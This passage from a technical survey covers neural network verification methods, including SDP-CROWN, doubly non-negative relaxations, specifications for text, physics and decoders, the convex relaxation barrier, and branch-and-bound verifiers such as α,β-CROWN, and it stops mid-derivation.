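If we sum these bounds over all the neurons, the constants total nρ/2. But the inputs can't all be at their extremes at once, because that point is outside the ball. Chiu and colleagues solve a small semidefinite program by hand to show that a constant of √n·ρ/2 is enough, with the same slopes.

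This is a large improvement for the toy network. The square of allowed inputs fits inside a disc of radius √2, which the first layer maps to a disc of radius 2. Fast-Lin's bound is x1 + 2, which is at most 3. SDP-CROWN lowers the constant in that bound from 2 to √2, so its bound is at most 1 + √2, or about 2.41, the same as the bound from the full semidefinite program.

Covering the square with a disc does no harm in this example, but in hundreds of dimensions a ball would usually be a very loose cover for a cube. Chiu and colleagues designed SDP-CROWN for attackers limited by Euclidean distance and tested it only against them, so their results are little evidence of how it would perform on the ℓ∞ cubes in SDP-FO's experiments.

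The method also needs a ball for every later layer. Chiu and colleagues get its radius by multiplying the input radius by the largest factor by which each weight matrix can stretch a vector. In an ordinary network this product can become very large, so they retrained all their test networks to keep it small. The networks were therefore not verification-agnostic, and some lost a lot of accuracy. The three MNIST networks classified between 79% and 89.5% of clean images correctly.

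On the largest CIFAR-10 network, SDP-CROWN certified 63.5% of 200 images at Euclidean radius 8/255, taking 73 seconds per image. α-CROWN certified 2.5%, and PGD attacks put the upper bound for any method at 72.5%. Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants was enough to certify 47.5%, so the retraining accounted for much of SDP-CROWN's success.

Chiu and colleagues describe SDP-CROWN as nearly as tight as full semidefinite methods, but they could run a full semidefinite program on only one of their networks. On that network, the full program certified 53% of the images, close to the upper bound from PGD attacks, while SDP-CROWN certified 32.5%.

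### SDP-CROWN without the retraining

*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, a 2026 follow-up by Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, tested networks that were not trained to be verified, including adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks from earlier verification research. On one of these, the original SDP-CROWN certified only 9% of the images at Euclidean radius 32/255.

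The problem is the shape SDP-CROWN uses to enclose each layer's inputs. A weight matrix turns a ball into an ellipsoid that is usually tilted. SDP-CROWN encloses this ellipsoid in another whose axes line up with the coordinates, which may be much too wide in some directions. The new version keeps the tilted ellipsoid and also adjusts the slopes of the linear bounds, which SDP-CROWN took from α-CROWN.

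Using the tilted ellipsoid exactly would require checking at every step that a large matrix has no negative eigenvalues. Chiu and colleagues instead require each diagonal entry to be at least as large as the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row, after a rescaling that they also optimize. This condition guarantees that a symmetric matrix has no negative eigenvalues, and it is much quicker to check. It excludes some valid multipliers, so the bound may be looser than the exact one, but the bound is still sound.

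| Network | Euclidean radius | Limit set by PGD | α-CROWN | Original SDP-CROWN | New version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 0.15 | 98% | 3% | 42% | 69% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.25 | 98.5% | 0% | 33% | 90.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 8/255 | 75.5% | 5% | 34.5% | 51.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 32/255 | 63.5% | 0.5% | 9% | 39.5% |

The new version took 4 to 25 seconds per image on these networks. Splitting the remaining cases by branch and bound raised the result in the last row to 49%.

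These certificates are far quicker to compute than SDP-FO's, but they cover a different set of changes. The Euclidean ball of radius 32/255 neither contains the cube with epsilon 2/255 nor fits inside it, so a certificate for one does not imply a certificate for the other.

### The doubly non-negative relaxation

A tighter semidefinite program could improve on SDP-FO, which was still loose. The doubly non-negative relaxation describes each neuron by two quantities, z and z − ẑ. Neither can be negative in a real network, so the product of any two such quantities can't be negative either. The relaxation therefore requires the matrix of these products to have no negative entries, as well as no negative eigenvalues.

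In the toy network, Stanford's program reaches its bound of 2.41 with a matrix that gives the product of z1 − ẑ1 and z2 − ẑ2 as about −0.21, which is impossible for real neurons. The new condition rules out this solution, and no other solution reaches 2.41, so the bound must fall. Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026), in *(DNN)²*, use the same two-neuron network to illustrate why the relaxation is tighter.

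To solve the larger program, they write its matrix as YYᵀ, where Y has only two columns. A matrix of this form never has negative eigenvalues, and the number of unknowns falls from about n² to 2n. But the problem is no longer convex, so the solver can get stuck at a local optimum. Unlike SDP-FO's multipliers, which always give a valid bound, a locally optimal Y may not give one, because a better solution elsewhere could still violate the specification.

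Zhang and colleagues therefore need a separate proof that their solution is the best for the whole relaxation. Such a proof exists if some set of multipliers makes a particular matrix free of negative eigenvalues. In the relaxation without the extra condition, the multipliers are usually unique, so one can calculate them and check the matrix. The non-negativity conditions allow many sets of multipliers, and the set the solver returns may fail the check even when the solution is the best possible. To find a set that passes, Zhang and colleagues make the matrix's smallest eigenvalue as large as they can.

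They tested the method on 100 networks of each size, all with random weights, two inputs and layers of only a few neurons, and compared the results with an exact solver. The relaxation was exact in all but two cases. The two-column method found the relaxation's optimum in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the network's shape, and the check never accepted a solution that was only locally optimal.

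The method is not yet practical for verifying larger networks. Finding the multipliers requires solving a semidefinite program as large as the one the two-column form was meant to avoid, and Zhang and colleagues used an interior-point solver for this. They leave a faster search to future work and don't know whether the relaxation will often be exact on larger, trained networks.

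## Specifications other than small changes to an image

In most experiments so far, the specification covered only images close to a given image and required that no wrong class score higher than the correct one. Researchers at DeepMind, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon also wrote specifications for text, lighting, physical systems and image generators. Some change the input set, and others change the output condition.

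### A limit on how many inputs may change

An attacker may be able to alter only a few pixels or sensor readings. Dvijotham and colleagues describe this with a set in which at most k coordinates change, each by at most ε. The set isn't convex, because halfway between a change to x1 alone and a change to x2 alone lies a change to both. But their Lagrangian dual uses the input set only to maximize a linear function, and a linear function has the same maximum over a set as over its convex hull. The attacker does best by changing the k inputs whose coefficients are largest in absolute value. If the coefficients are a_1, a_2 and so on, the function can therefore rise by at most

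ε × (the sum of the k largest |a_i|).

The dual can handle any bounded set over which one can quickly maximize a linear function, even a set of spanning trees in a graph.

Suppose only one of the toy network's two inputs may move away from 0. The true maximum of z1 + z2 is still 2, at (1, 0). If the hidden neurons keep their old ranges, from −2 to 2, the dual's best bound is still 3. But the one-input limit keeps x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 between −1 and 1, and with these ranges even interval arithmetic gives the exact maximum, 2. The limit improves the bound here only if one also uses it to compute the ranges. Dvijotham and colleagues report no experiment with this kind of attack.

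### Word substitutions

In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) considered an attacker who can replace every word of a text with a similar one. Raghunathan and Liang, two members of this Stanford team, had helped devise the semidefinite certificates, but for text the team used interval bounds and trained its networks with them.

Networks for text represent each word as a vector. Jia and colleagues choose a word's substitutes from the eight words with the nearest vectors. Other researchers had adjusted these vectors to keep words of opposite meaning apart. At test time, Jia and colleagues also exclude substitutes to which a language model gives too low a probability in the sentence. A typical film review in the IMDB data set still has about 10^31 permitted versions.

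Treating all neighbouring words as the same word does not avoid the problem, because neighbours link up in chains. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words, these chains would merge 19,122 words into one, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

Jia and colleagues instead relax each set of substitutes to the smallest box that contains all their vectors, then pass the boxes through the network. Because text networks often multiply two neurons' values, Jia and colleagues bound each product by the smallest and largest of the four products of the interval endpoints. They also bound softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, using the fact that a class's probability is highest when its own score is at its upper limit and all the others are at their lower limits.

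A box also contains many points that aren't words. Suppose the toy network reads one word with the vector (0, 0), and its substitutes lie at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Over these three words, z1 + z2 is at most 2. The box around them also contains (1, 1), and interval arithmetic on the box gives a bound of 3. If we compute z1 and z2 for each word before drawing the box, each neuron is at most 1 and the bound is 2. Jia and colleagues likewise transform each word's vector with a trainable layer before drawing the box. Without this step, they could not get a convolutional network above 52.2% certified accuracy on their development data.

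The two test tasks were deciding whether an IMDB review is positive and deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (the SNLI data set). The attack is a genetic algorithm that searches for harmful substitutions. Data augmentation adds randomly altered texts to the training data.

| Task and network | Training | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
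| IMDB, convolutional | ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| IMDB, convolutional | data augmentation | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| IMDB, convolutional | interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| SNLI, bag of words | ordinary | 40.5% | 2.3% |
| SNLI, bag of words | data augmentation | 68.5% | 7.7% |
| SNLI, bag of words | interval bounds | 75.0% | 72.7% |

Interval training lowered accuracy on unaltered texts from 89% to 81% on IMDB and from 83% to 79% on SNLI. On SNLI, data augmentation gave fairly similar accuracy under attack, so the main advantage of interval training there is the proof of robustness. Certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while running the attack on the same reviews took more than three hours.

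An LSTM, a network that reads a text one word at a time, reached a certified accuracy of only 63.0% on IMDB, probably because the interval bounds get looser with each word. Jia and colleagues left open whether these bounds can be used to prove anything useful about networks that produce text, such as translation systems.

### Typing errors

DeepMind's version appeared the same month in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019). It lets the attacker make up to δ substitutions, each replacing a word with a synonym or a character with one next to it on the keyboard.

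A box around all the permitted sentences would ignore this limit, because it would also contain sentences in which every character had changed. Huang and colleagues use a tighter shape. Let s0 be the vector for the original sentence, and let s1 and s2 be the vectors for two sentences that each contain one typo, in different places. The sentence with both typos has the vector

s0 + (s1 − s0) + (s2 − s0),

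which is halfway between s0 + 2(s1 − s0) and s0 + 2(s2 − s0). In general, one can stretch every single-typo change by a factor of δ and take the convex hull of the resulting points and s0. This hull, which they call a simplex, contains every sentence with up to δ typos. Each neuron in the first layer reaches its extremes at corners of the hull, so it is enough to evaluate that layer at the corners. Ordinary interval arithmetic does the rest.

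Unlike an image, a text has a finite number of permitted versions. For small δ, Huang and colleagues could therefore try them all and find the exact worst-case accuracy. With three typos, one test sentence had 1,436,026 versions.

| Task | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Exact worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences, 3 typos | PGD-style adversarial | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
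| Film-review sentences, 3 typos | interval bounds | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| Film-review sentences, 3 synonyms | PGD-style adversarial | 85.0% | 76.8% | 74.6% |
| Film-review sentences, 3 synonyms | interval bounds | 81.7% | 77.2% | 76.5% |
| News articles, 2 typos | PGD-style adversarial | 90.5% | 85.5% | 81.6% |
| News articles, 2 typos | interval bounds | 87.6% | 87.1% | 87.1% |

For three typos, the attack badly overestimated the robustness of the adversarially trained network. In one sentence, the attack missed that changing "seen" to "sern" flipped a network's answer. For synonyms, where no sentence had more than 5,136 versions, the attack's estimate was nearly exact, and interval training gained only two percentage points.

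An interval certificate takes two passes through the network, however many versions a sentence has. Huang and colleagues report that it certified about as many sentences as exhaustive search on the interval-trained network. On other networks the bounds were very loose, partly because the vectors of synonyms can be far apart. They tested networks with only a few layers and expect the bounds to be looser in deeper ones.

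*SAFER* (2020) instead certifies a smoothed classifier against word substitutions. This classifier averages a network's predictions over random substitutions. No permitted change to the text can shift any class's average by more than a known amount q, so if the winning class leads by more than 2q on the original text, it wins on every permitted version. As with smoothing for images, the method works with any network structure.

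### Perturbation sets learned from examples

Nobody has a simple formula for all the ways in which a change of lighting can alter a photograph. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, learn the set from pairs of images that show the same thing before and after a change. They train a generator g, which takes an image x and a short code z and produces an altered image. The perturbation set is

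{ g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε }.

The ball now contains codes instead of images. The generator is part of a conditional variational autoencoder, in which an encoder learns to represent each observed change as a code and the generator learns to reproduce the change from that code.

To certify a classifier over this set, we can treat the generator and the classifier as one network whose input is z. Suppose a generator for the toy network turns a code t between −1 and 1 into the input (t, t). The smallest box around its outputs is the whole square, where interval arithmetic gives a bound of 4. If we substitute the generator into the network, x1 + x2 becomes 2t and x1 − x2 becomes 0, and the bound is 2, which is exact. A real generator has many nonlinear layers, and a convex relaxation would lose precision in each.

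Wong and Kolter used randomized smoothing for their certificates, so they did not need to relax the generator. They report networks that are certifiably robust to common image corruptions, such as blur and simulated weather, and to changes in lighting. The guarantees have the usual limits of smoothing.

### Conditions on several answers

Other specifications keep the usual input set but require more than a correct class. Dvijotham and colleagues ask how far an attacker who perturbs two images of handwritten digits can move the sum of the predictions from the true sum. The perturbations to the two images can total at most ε.

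They leave out the details of their method, but an example shows how ordinary certificates can help. Suppose the digits are 3 and 5, and the attacker has a total budget of 0.06. Certificates show that turning the 3 into an 8 requires a change of at least 0.04, that turning the 5 into a 9 requires at least 0.03, and that no other error is possible within the budget. Making both errors would require at least 0.07, so the attacker can cause only one of them, and the sum is wrong by at most 5.

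Their other task concerns a network that predicts, day by day, whether a software project on GitHub will receive more than 40 commits (saved changes to its code) within 250 days. An attacker may alter the network's inputs by up to 3% each day, and the aim is to limit how often the prediction switches between yes and no. The dual bound first determines which answers the attacker might be able to cause on each day. Dynamic programming, which builds the worst sequence one day at a time, then finds the largest number of switches those answers allow. If both answers are possible on the first two days and only "yes" on the next two, the worst sequence is yes, no, yes, yes, with two switches.

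If the dual bound is too loose to rule out an answer, the method counts that answer as possible, so the result can be too high but never too low. In both tasks, Dvijotham and colleagues compared their upper bounds with the worst outcome an attack could find. They describe the digit-sum bounds as tight.

### Energy in a learned pendulum

A pendulum slowed by friction loses energy, so a network that predicts its motion should never predict a gain. Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, turn this law into a specification. A pendulum with mass m and length L, at height h and with angular velocity ω, has the energy

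E = mgh + ½mL²ω²,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If h′ and ω′ are the network's predictions for the next moment, the condition is

F = mg(h′ − h) + ½mL²(ω′² − ω²) ≤ 0.

Unlike the usual condition, F depends on the inputs as well as the outputs, and it contains squares. Qin and colleagues relax the network with the triangle relaxation, so the remaining difficulty is to maximize F. The height terms are linear. The term with −ω² curves downwards, and a convex program can maximize such a function exactly. Only ω′² needs a relaxation, because it curves upwards. If ω′ lies between l and u, the straight line joining the ends of the curve gives

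ω′² ≤ (l + u)ω′ − lu.

The line is furthest above the curve in the middle of the range, where the gap is (u − l)²/4. Tripling the width of the range therefore makes the largest error nine times as big.

For example, if m and L are 1 and a crude network leaves the height unchanged and predicts ω′ = 0.9ω, then F = −0.095ω², which is never positive, so the specification holds. For ω between 0.9 and 1.1, the relaxed maximum is −0.077, the same as the true one, and the proof succeeds. For ω between −1 and 1, ω′ lies between −0.9 and 0.9, and the line replaces ω′² with 0.81 everywhere. The relaxed maximum is then 0.405, at ω = 0, and the proof fails.

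Qin and colleagues give a relaxation for any quadratic condition. Like Stanford's second semidefinite program, it requires a matrix of products to have no negative eigenvalues. The energy formula contains no products of two different variables, so this requirement should add nothing to the bounds on the squares. In their test, the relaxation nevertheless certified 0.9 percentage points more states for small perturbations and up to 4.8 points more for larger ones. Their formulas do not explain this gain, which may come from how the software handled the squares.

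They tested a network with 120 parameters, trained on a simulated pendulum. For perturbations of up to 0.02, they certified 70.00% of the test states. A search over a grid of about 239,000 points found no violation for 73.98%, so at most four percent of the test states met the specification without being certified. At 0.06, the gap between the two methods was 22.05 percentage points, probably in part because the line's error grows quadratically.

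They also compared this network, trained with a penalty for energy errors, with one trained only to predict the next state. At 0.06, they report certifying 64.16% of states with the penalty and 34.53% without it. The first figure conflicts with their grid search, which implies at most about 52% for the network with the penalty. The ordinary network was slightly more accurate over a single step. But when each network predicted 200 steps in a row, the ordinary network's pendulum kept swinging, while the other's came to rest as a real one would. The energy condition evidently captures something that one-step accuracy misses, although testing long predictions would have revealed the difference without a proof.

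*Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) presents a method for checking conditions over time in systems where a network's output affects its next input. In one of its benchmarks, which come from an annual verification competition, a network with two hidden layers of 25 neurons controls an inverted pendulum whose angle starts between 1.0 and 1.2. The angle must lie between 0 and 1 at every step from the tenth to the twentieth. The possible states after each step become the inputs to the next, so a loose bound at one step can loosen all the later ones. The method uses a combinatorial description of these states instead of a convex relaxation of the kind used at DeepMind.

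### Conditions on probabilities

Some mistakes matter more than others. For a self-driving car, Qin and colleagues note, confusing a dog with a cat may be acceptable, but confusing a tree with a car is not. They give each pair of classes a distance and require the average distance from the correct class, weighted by the network's probabilities, to stay below a threshold θ. If d_j is the distance to class j and y_j is the network's score for it, the condition is

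Σ d_j·exp(y_j) / Σ exp(y_j) ≤ θ.

Multiplying by the denominator, which is always positive, gives

Σ (d_j − θ)·exp(y_j) ≤ 0.

The exponential curves upwards, so its relaxation resembles the one for the squares. A straight line above the curve replaces the exponential where d_j − θ is positive, and the exponential can stay as it is where d_j − θ is negative.

On CIFAR-10, they used distances from WordNet, a database of how words are related, and a threshold of 0.23. For changes of up to 6/255, the share of images they certified was within 0.9 percentage points of the share for which an attack found no violation.

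They also revisited the sum of handwritten digits, requiring the average error to stay below 1. This condition involves multiplying the probabilities for the separate digits, and the relaxation becomes looser with each factor. At 2/255, the gap between certificate and attack is given in an appendix as 4.2 percentage points for two digits, 14.1 for three and 26.1 for four, though the main text gives a gap of less than 1.5 points for two digits.

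Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues at DeepMind later extended the dual approach to specifications with random inputs or a random network. Suppose the toy network's inputs vary at random within the square and average (0, 0). Fast-Lin bounds z1 + z2 above by x1 + 2, so the average of that sum is at most 2. The highest average possible is 1, which occurs, for instance, when the input is (0, 1) half the time and (0, −1) the other half. To tighten bounds like this, Berrada and colleagues replace the dual's multipliers, which weight each violation by a fixed number, with functions of the neurons' values.

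### An image decoder

Dathathri and colleagues tested SDP-FO, their semidefinite method, on a decoder, a network that turns a short code into an image. In *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, they require small changes to the code to leave the decoded image close to the original image s:

‖s − D(z)‖² ≤ τ for every z with |z_i − c_i| ≤ α·σ_i.

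Here D is the decoder, c is the encoder's code for s, and σ_i is the encoder's uncertainty about coordinate i. The radius α is thus a multiple of that uncertainty.

A semidefinite program can include this squared error directly because its unknowns stand for products of neuron values. If the toy network is a decoder with outputs z1 and z2, and the original image is (0, 0), the squared error is z1² + z2².

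| Method | Upper bound on z1² + z2² |
|---|---|
| True maximum | 4 |
| Semidefinite program | 4 |
| Linear program, with a line above each square | 6 |
| Interval arithmetic | 8 |

Interval arithmetic lets both outputs reach 2 at once. In the semidefinite program, the ReLU equations keep each output vector no longer than its input vector, and the squared lengths of the two input vectors sum to at most 4. The program's bound is therefore exact, although for z1 + z2 the same program gave 2.41 instead of 2.

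The tested decoder generates MNIST digits and has about 10,000 activations. SDP-FO certified half of 100 test images at a radius of about 0.5, while interval bounds certified half only at about 0.01. SDP-FO's radius was about 50 times larger partly because its relaxation is tighter and partly because the decoder had not been trained to suit interval bounds.

### What a specification leaves out

A proof shows only that a network meets its specification, and some of these specifications permit clearly bad behaviour. A network that gave each of CIFAR-10's ten classes a probability of 10%, whatever the image, would satisfy Qin and colleagues' condition on label distances. By their table of distances, its average label distance would be at most 0.225, below the threshold of 0.23. The condition can still expose a network that is confident of a class distant from the true one, but a certificate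 that a network meets the condition doesn't show that the network recognizes anything.

The decoder's threshold is also loose. Dathathri and colleagues set τ to 40.97, the median squared distance between an MNIST image and the nearest image of a different digit. For about half of the images, an image of a different digit is therefore within the permitted error, and the certificate can't rule out that the decoder produces it.

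Input sets raise the same problem. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, states the pendulum condition for every possible state. Qin and colleagues would also like to cover all reasonable inputs, but ask what would count as a reasonable input to a digit recognizer. They settle for small regions around test examples, because inputs close to a valid example are probably valid too. Their certificates don't cover pendulum states far from the test states.

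Jia and colleagues answer the objection by limiting their claim. They call robustness to word substitutions necessary but not sufficient for understanding language, and they leave insertions and deletions to future work. This answer is fair when a network fails on word substitutions, since failing on such small changes is a real fault. But it also means that a certificate covers far fewer changes than people make when they rephrase a sentence.

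Learning the set of allowed changes from data could bring it closer to real changes, but the specification then depends on another network that may be wrong. Wong and Kolter expect learned sets to face intense scrutiny and propose two tests. One checks whether the set contains a close approximation of each real altered image, and the other checks whether the generator gives such images a high probability. Both tests can use images held out from training. Wong and Kolter also prove that training a conditional variational autoencoder well enough produces a set with both properties, though they concede that the theoretical limits may not be achievable in practice.

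The tests address only part of the objection. For lighting, the average approximation error was 0.006, so real images typically lie near the learned set but not in it, and a certificate for the set doesn't strictly apply to them. The average can also be low even if the generator reproduces a few changes badly. Neither test checks whether every generated image still shows the same thing. If some do not, the specification requires the wrong answer for them.

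Dathathri and colleagues argue that a verifier must be able to handle such generators. Their argument concerns how to compute the proof, not whether the generator is right.

A more direct defence is that many properties have no exact definition. *Neurosymbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* observes that if we could formally define what a detector should detect, we could program the definition and would not need machine learning. It proposes a specification language that combines logical rules with "specification networks", which stand in for concepts nobody can define formally. A rule such as "if there is a stop sign ahead, brake" could use one network to recognize the sign and constrain another that controls the car. The proof shows that the controller brakes whenever the first network reports a sign. If that network overlooks a sign covered in snow, the proof is still valid but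 doesn't guarantee that the car will stop. Only testing can estimate how often this happens.

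## The limit of neuron-by-neuron relaxations and the move into complete verifiers

A verifier cannot prove even a well-chosen specification if its bound is too loose. By 2019, researchers had many fast ways to bound a network by relaxing each ReLU separately. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, argued that a better method of this kind would not close the gap between certificates and attacks, because almost all of these methods have the same best possible bound.

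### One framework for many bounds

Salman and colleagues, from Microsoft Research and UCLA, describe the methods as versions of one problem. It keeps the linear layers exact and replaces the activation function, over each neuron's range, with two simpler functions, a convex one below it and a concave one above it. For a ReLU, the tightest pair is max(0, ẑ) and the top edge of the triangle, so the tightest problem of this kind is Ehlers's linear program.

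Most methods, including Fast-Lin, CROWN, and Wong and Kolter's bound, give up some of that tightness for speed by using a single straight line on each side. DeepZ and Neurify use the same parallel lines as Fast-Lin, and DeepPoly resembles CROWN.

DeepMind's Lagrangian dual starts from the exact network instead of a relaxed one, but its best bound for ReLU networks still equals the linear program's, as Dvijotham and colleagues had already shown. Salman and colleagues extend this to other activation functions, including sigmoid and tanh, and to max pooling over separate windows. They also prove, under mild conditions, that a relaxed problem and its dual have the same optimum.

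All these methods therefore share a limit, which Salman and colleagues call the convex relaxation barrier. For the toy network, the barrier is 3. The linear program, Wong and Kolter's bound, Fast-Lin and DeepMind's dual all reach it, and none can go lower. Semidefinite relaxations, randomized smoothing and exact solvers are outside the framework.

### Solving the linear programs to optimality

The barrier matters in practice only if it is far from a network's true robustness. To measure that gap, Salman and colleagues computed the barrier for real networks. They solved linear programs to find the tightest range the relaxation allows for every hidden neuron, then solved a final one for each wrong class.

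Salman and colleagues solved around 100 million linear programs in total, using more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. They estimate that a network with 10,000 neurons needs about 100,000 programs for ten images, which would take eleven days at ten seconds per program.

For one experiment, they trained MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. They also ran Tjeng and colleagues' exact solver with a one-hour limit.

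| Training | Epsilon | Error under PGD | Certified error, exact solver | Certified error, linear programs at their optimum | Certified error, Wong and Kolter's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.06% | 13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37% | 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| PGD attacks | 0.05 | 6.06% | 11.38% | 23.29% | 33.09% |
| PGD attacks | 0.1 | 15.86% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
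| Linear-programming bound | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| Linear-programming bound | 0.3 | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

On the networks with ordinary or PGD training, solving the linear programs in full closed at most a little more than a third of the gap between Wong and Kolter's certified error and the error under PGD, and often much less. Weak attacks can't explain all of the remaining gap, because for the PGD-trained network at epsilon 0.1, the exact solver proved robustness for images that the linear programs could not certify, and these made up at least 27% of the test set.

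The relaxation is much tighter on the networks trained with it. At epsilon 0.3, the linear programs come within a third of a percentage point of the exact answer, so Wong and Kolter's shortcut causes nearly all the looseness in their figure. But that network misclassifies 39% of unaltered images.

In another experiment, Salman and colleagues looked for the largest epsilon they could certify around each of ten images, and compared it with the smallest at which PGD found an adversarial example. These are some of the averages for MNIST:

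| Network | Training | Certified, Wong and Kolter's bound | Certified, linear programs at their optimum | PGD succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | ordinary | 0.015 | 0.019 | 0.053 |
| Small convolutional | PGD attacks | 0.073 | 0.086 | 0.155 |
| Small convolutional | linear-programming bound | 0.153 | 0.161 | 0.227 |
| Nine hidden layers of 500 | PGD attacks | 0.021 | 0.029 | 0.129 |

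Ten images is a small sample, but the pattern held across many architectures. Salman and colleagues also found wide gaps on networks with random weights, so training does not seem to be the cause.

They acknowledge that the barrier need not prevent certified training, since DeepMind had trained its best networks on interval bounds, which are even looser. They still expect tighter estimates to give better results in every case. Jovanović and colleagues later found that training with tighter relaxations often produced worse networks.

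### Relaxing a neuron over all its inputs

Salman and colleagues attribute the looseness to several causes: the ranges treat the neurons in a layer as independent, errors in the ranges build up from layer to layer, and every unstable ReLU adds further looseness. Each cause suggests a different way past the barrier.

Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, still relax one neuron at a time, but they include the weighted sum that comes before the ReLU. In the toy network, the triangle for z1 depends only on the sum x1 + x2. At the input (1, 0) the sum is 1, and the triangle allows z1 to be as high as 1.5. The new relaxation uses the two inputs separately:

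z1 ≤ 1 + x1 and z1 ≤ 1 + x2.

Both inequalities are true because neither input can exceed 1 and neither right-hand side can be negative. The top edge of the triangle, z1 ≤ (x1 + x2 + 2)/2, is the average of the two. At (1, 0), the new inequalities limit z1 to 1, its actual value.

The corresponding inequalities for the other neuron are z2 ≤ 1 + x1 and z2 ≤ 1 − x2. Adding z1 ≤ 1 + x2 to z2 ≤ 1 − x2 gives z1 + z2 ≤ 2, which is the true maximum. If both neurons have a bias of −t, for any t between 0 and 2, the relaxation also gives the exact maximum, 2 − t.

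For a neuron ReLU(w·x + b) with many inputs, let L_i be the end of input i's range that makes the weighted sum lowest, and U_i the end that makes it highest. For a set I of inputs, let ℓ(I) be the weighted sum, including b, when the inputs in I are at L_i and the rest are at U_i. If ℓ(I) is at least 0 but would become negative after adding one more input h to I, then

z ≤ Σ w_i(x_i − L_i) + ℓ(I)·(x_h − L_h)/(U_h − L_h),

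where the sum runs over the inputs in I. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues prove that these inequalities, together with z ≥ 0, z ≥ w·x + b and the input ranges, describe the smallest convex region that contains the neuron's inputs and output.

A neuron with 100 inputs may have about 5 × 10^30 inequalities, far too many to list. But a solver can start with the triangle and add only the inequalities that its current solution violates. To find the most violated one, it sorts the inputs by how far each has moved from L_i towards U_i, then adds them to I in that order until the next input, h, would make ℓ(I) negative. On the toy network, the linear program's solution is (1, 0), with both outputs at 1.5. The procedure returns z1 ≤ 1 + x2 and z2 ≤ 1 − x2, which lower the bound from 3 to 2.

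Tjandraatmadja and colleagues built two verifiers on this idea. OptC2V solves linear programs with the extra inequalities, and FastC2V uses them in a backward pass like Fast-Lin's. They report that even FastC2V certified more than the linear program with triangles at every neuron. The barrier therefore applies to methods that relax a ReLU using only the range of its summed input, not to every method that treats neurons one at a time.

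The new relaxation also builds on work in exact verification. Four of its six authors had earlier published a mixed-integer formulation whose relaxed version describes the same region.

### Relaxing several neurons together

This relaxation still assumes that a neuron's inputs vary independently, which is rarely true after the first layer. It has no benefit for a neuron with only one input.

A relaxation can instead treat several neurons jointly. In the toy network, the pairs (ẑ1, ẑ2) that real inputs produce fill the diamond |ẑ1| + |ẑ2| ≤ 2. A ReLU's output is at most the absolute value of its input, so z1 + z2 ≤ 2 everywhere on the diamond. A joint relaxation can include this inequality, while two separate triangles allow z1 + z2 to reach 3.

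The diamond is essential because a joint relaxation helps only if it includes some link between the neurons' inputs. Salman and colleagues prove that if each neuron's input may vary independently within its range, the tightest convex region for a whole layer of ReLUs is just the combination of the separate triangles. Joint relaxations also become harder to compute as the group grows, because each extra neuron can double the number of on/off combinations.

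Tjandraatmadja and colleagues cite kPoly as a method of this kind and say it takes more computation than theirs. They report that their methods certified more images than kPoly in several cases. Semidefinite relaxations also link neurons, though on the toy network they give 2.41.

### Splitting the unstable neurons

Branch and bound, the method mixed-integer solvers use, splits an unstable neuron into its on and off cases, neither of which needs the triangle relaxation. It bounds each case and keeps splitting those whose bound doesn't yet prove the specification. The largest bound among the final cases holds for the whole input set.

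| Case | Relaxed upper bound on z1 + z2 |
|---|---|
| No split | 3 |
| z1 off | 2 |
| z1 on | 3 |
| z1 on, z2 on | 2 |
| z1 on, z2 off | 2 |

With z1 on, the bound stays at 3. This is because z1 is 2 at the input (1, 1), and the triangle still allows z2 to be 1 there, although its true value is 0. Splitting z2 removes that triangle too, and the bound falls to the true maximum of 2.

With a tighter relaxation, a solver needs to check fewer cases. The linear program needs both splits to prove that z1 + z2 never exceeds 2.5, while a semidefinite program needs none. But a solver may have to bound thousands of cases, so it can finish sooner with bounds that are quick to compute, even if they require more splits.

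How a network is trained also affects the number of cases. In *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, Tsay (2026) applies this idea outside verification, to networks that approximate a complicated function within a larger optimization problem. Tsay penalizes wide neuron ranges, unstable neurons and the gap between the relaxation and the network at the training points. These penalties cut the exact solver's running time by up to four orders of magnitude, with competitive accuracy.

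### From CROWN to α,β-CROWN

Ehlers's solver and the mixed-integer solvers already bounded their cases with linear programs. Newer solvers replace most of these programs with fast backward passes, which graphics processors can run for many cases at once.

The verifier α,β-CROWN is the most successful example. Its faculty lead, Huan Zhang of the University of Illinois, co-authored the barrier paper, which had suggested combining branch and bound with convex relaxation. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), includes the team's description of how the verifier works.

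The α part, α-CROWN, uses gradient ascent to find the best slope α for each lower line, z ≥ α·ẑ, which Wong and Kolter had fixed with a formula. For the toy network, with the same α for both neurons,

z1 + z2 ≥ α(x1 + x2) + α(x1 − x2) = 2α·x1 ≥ −2α.

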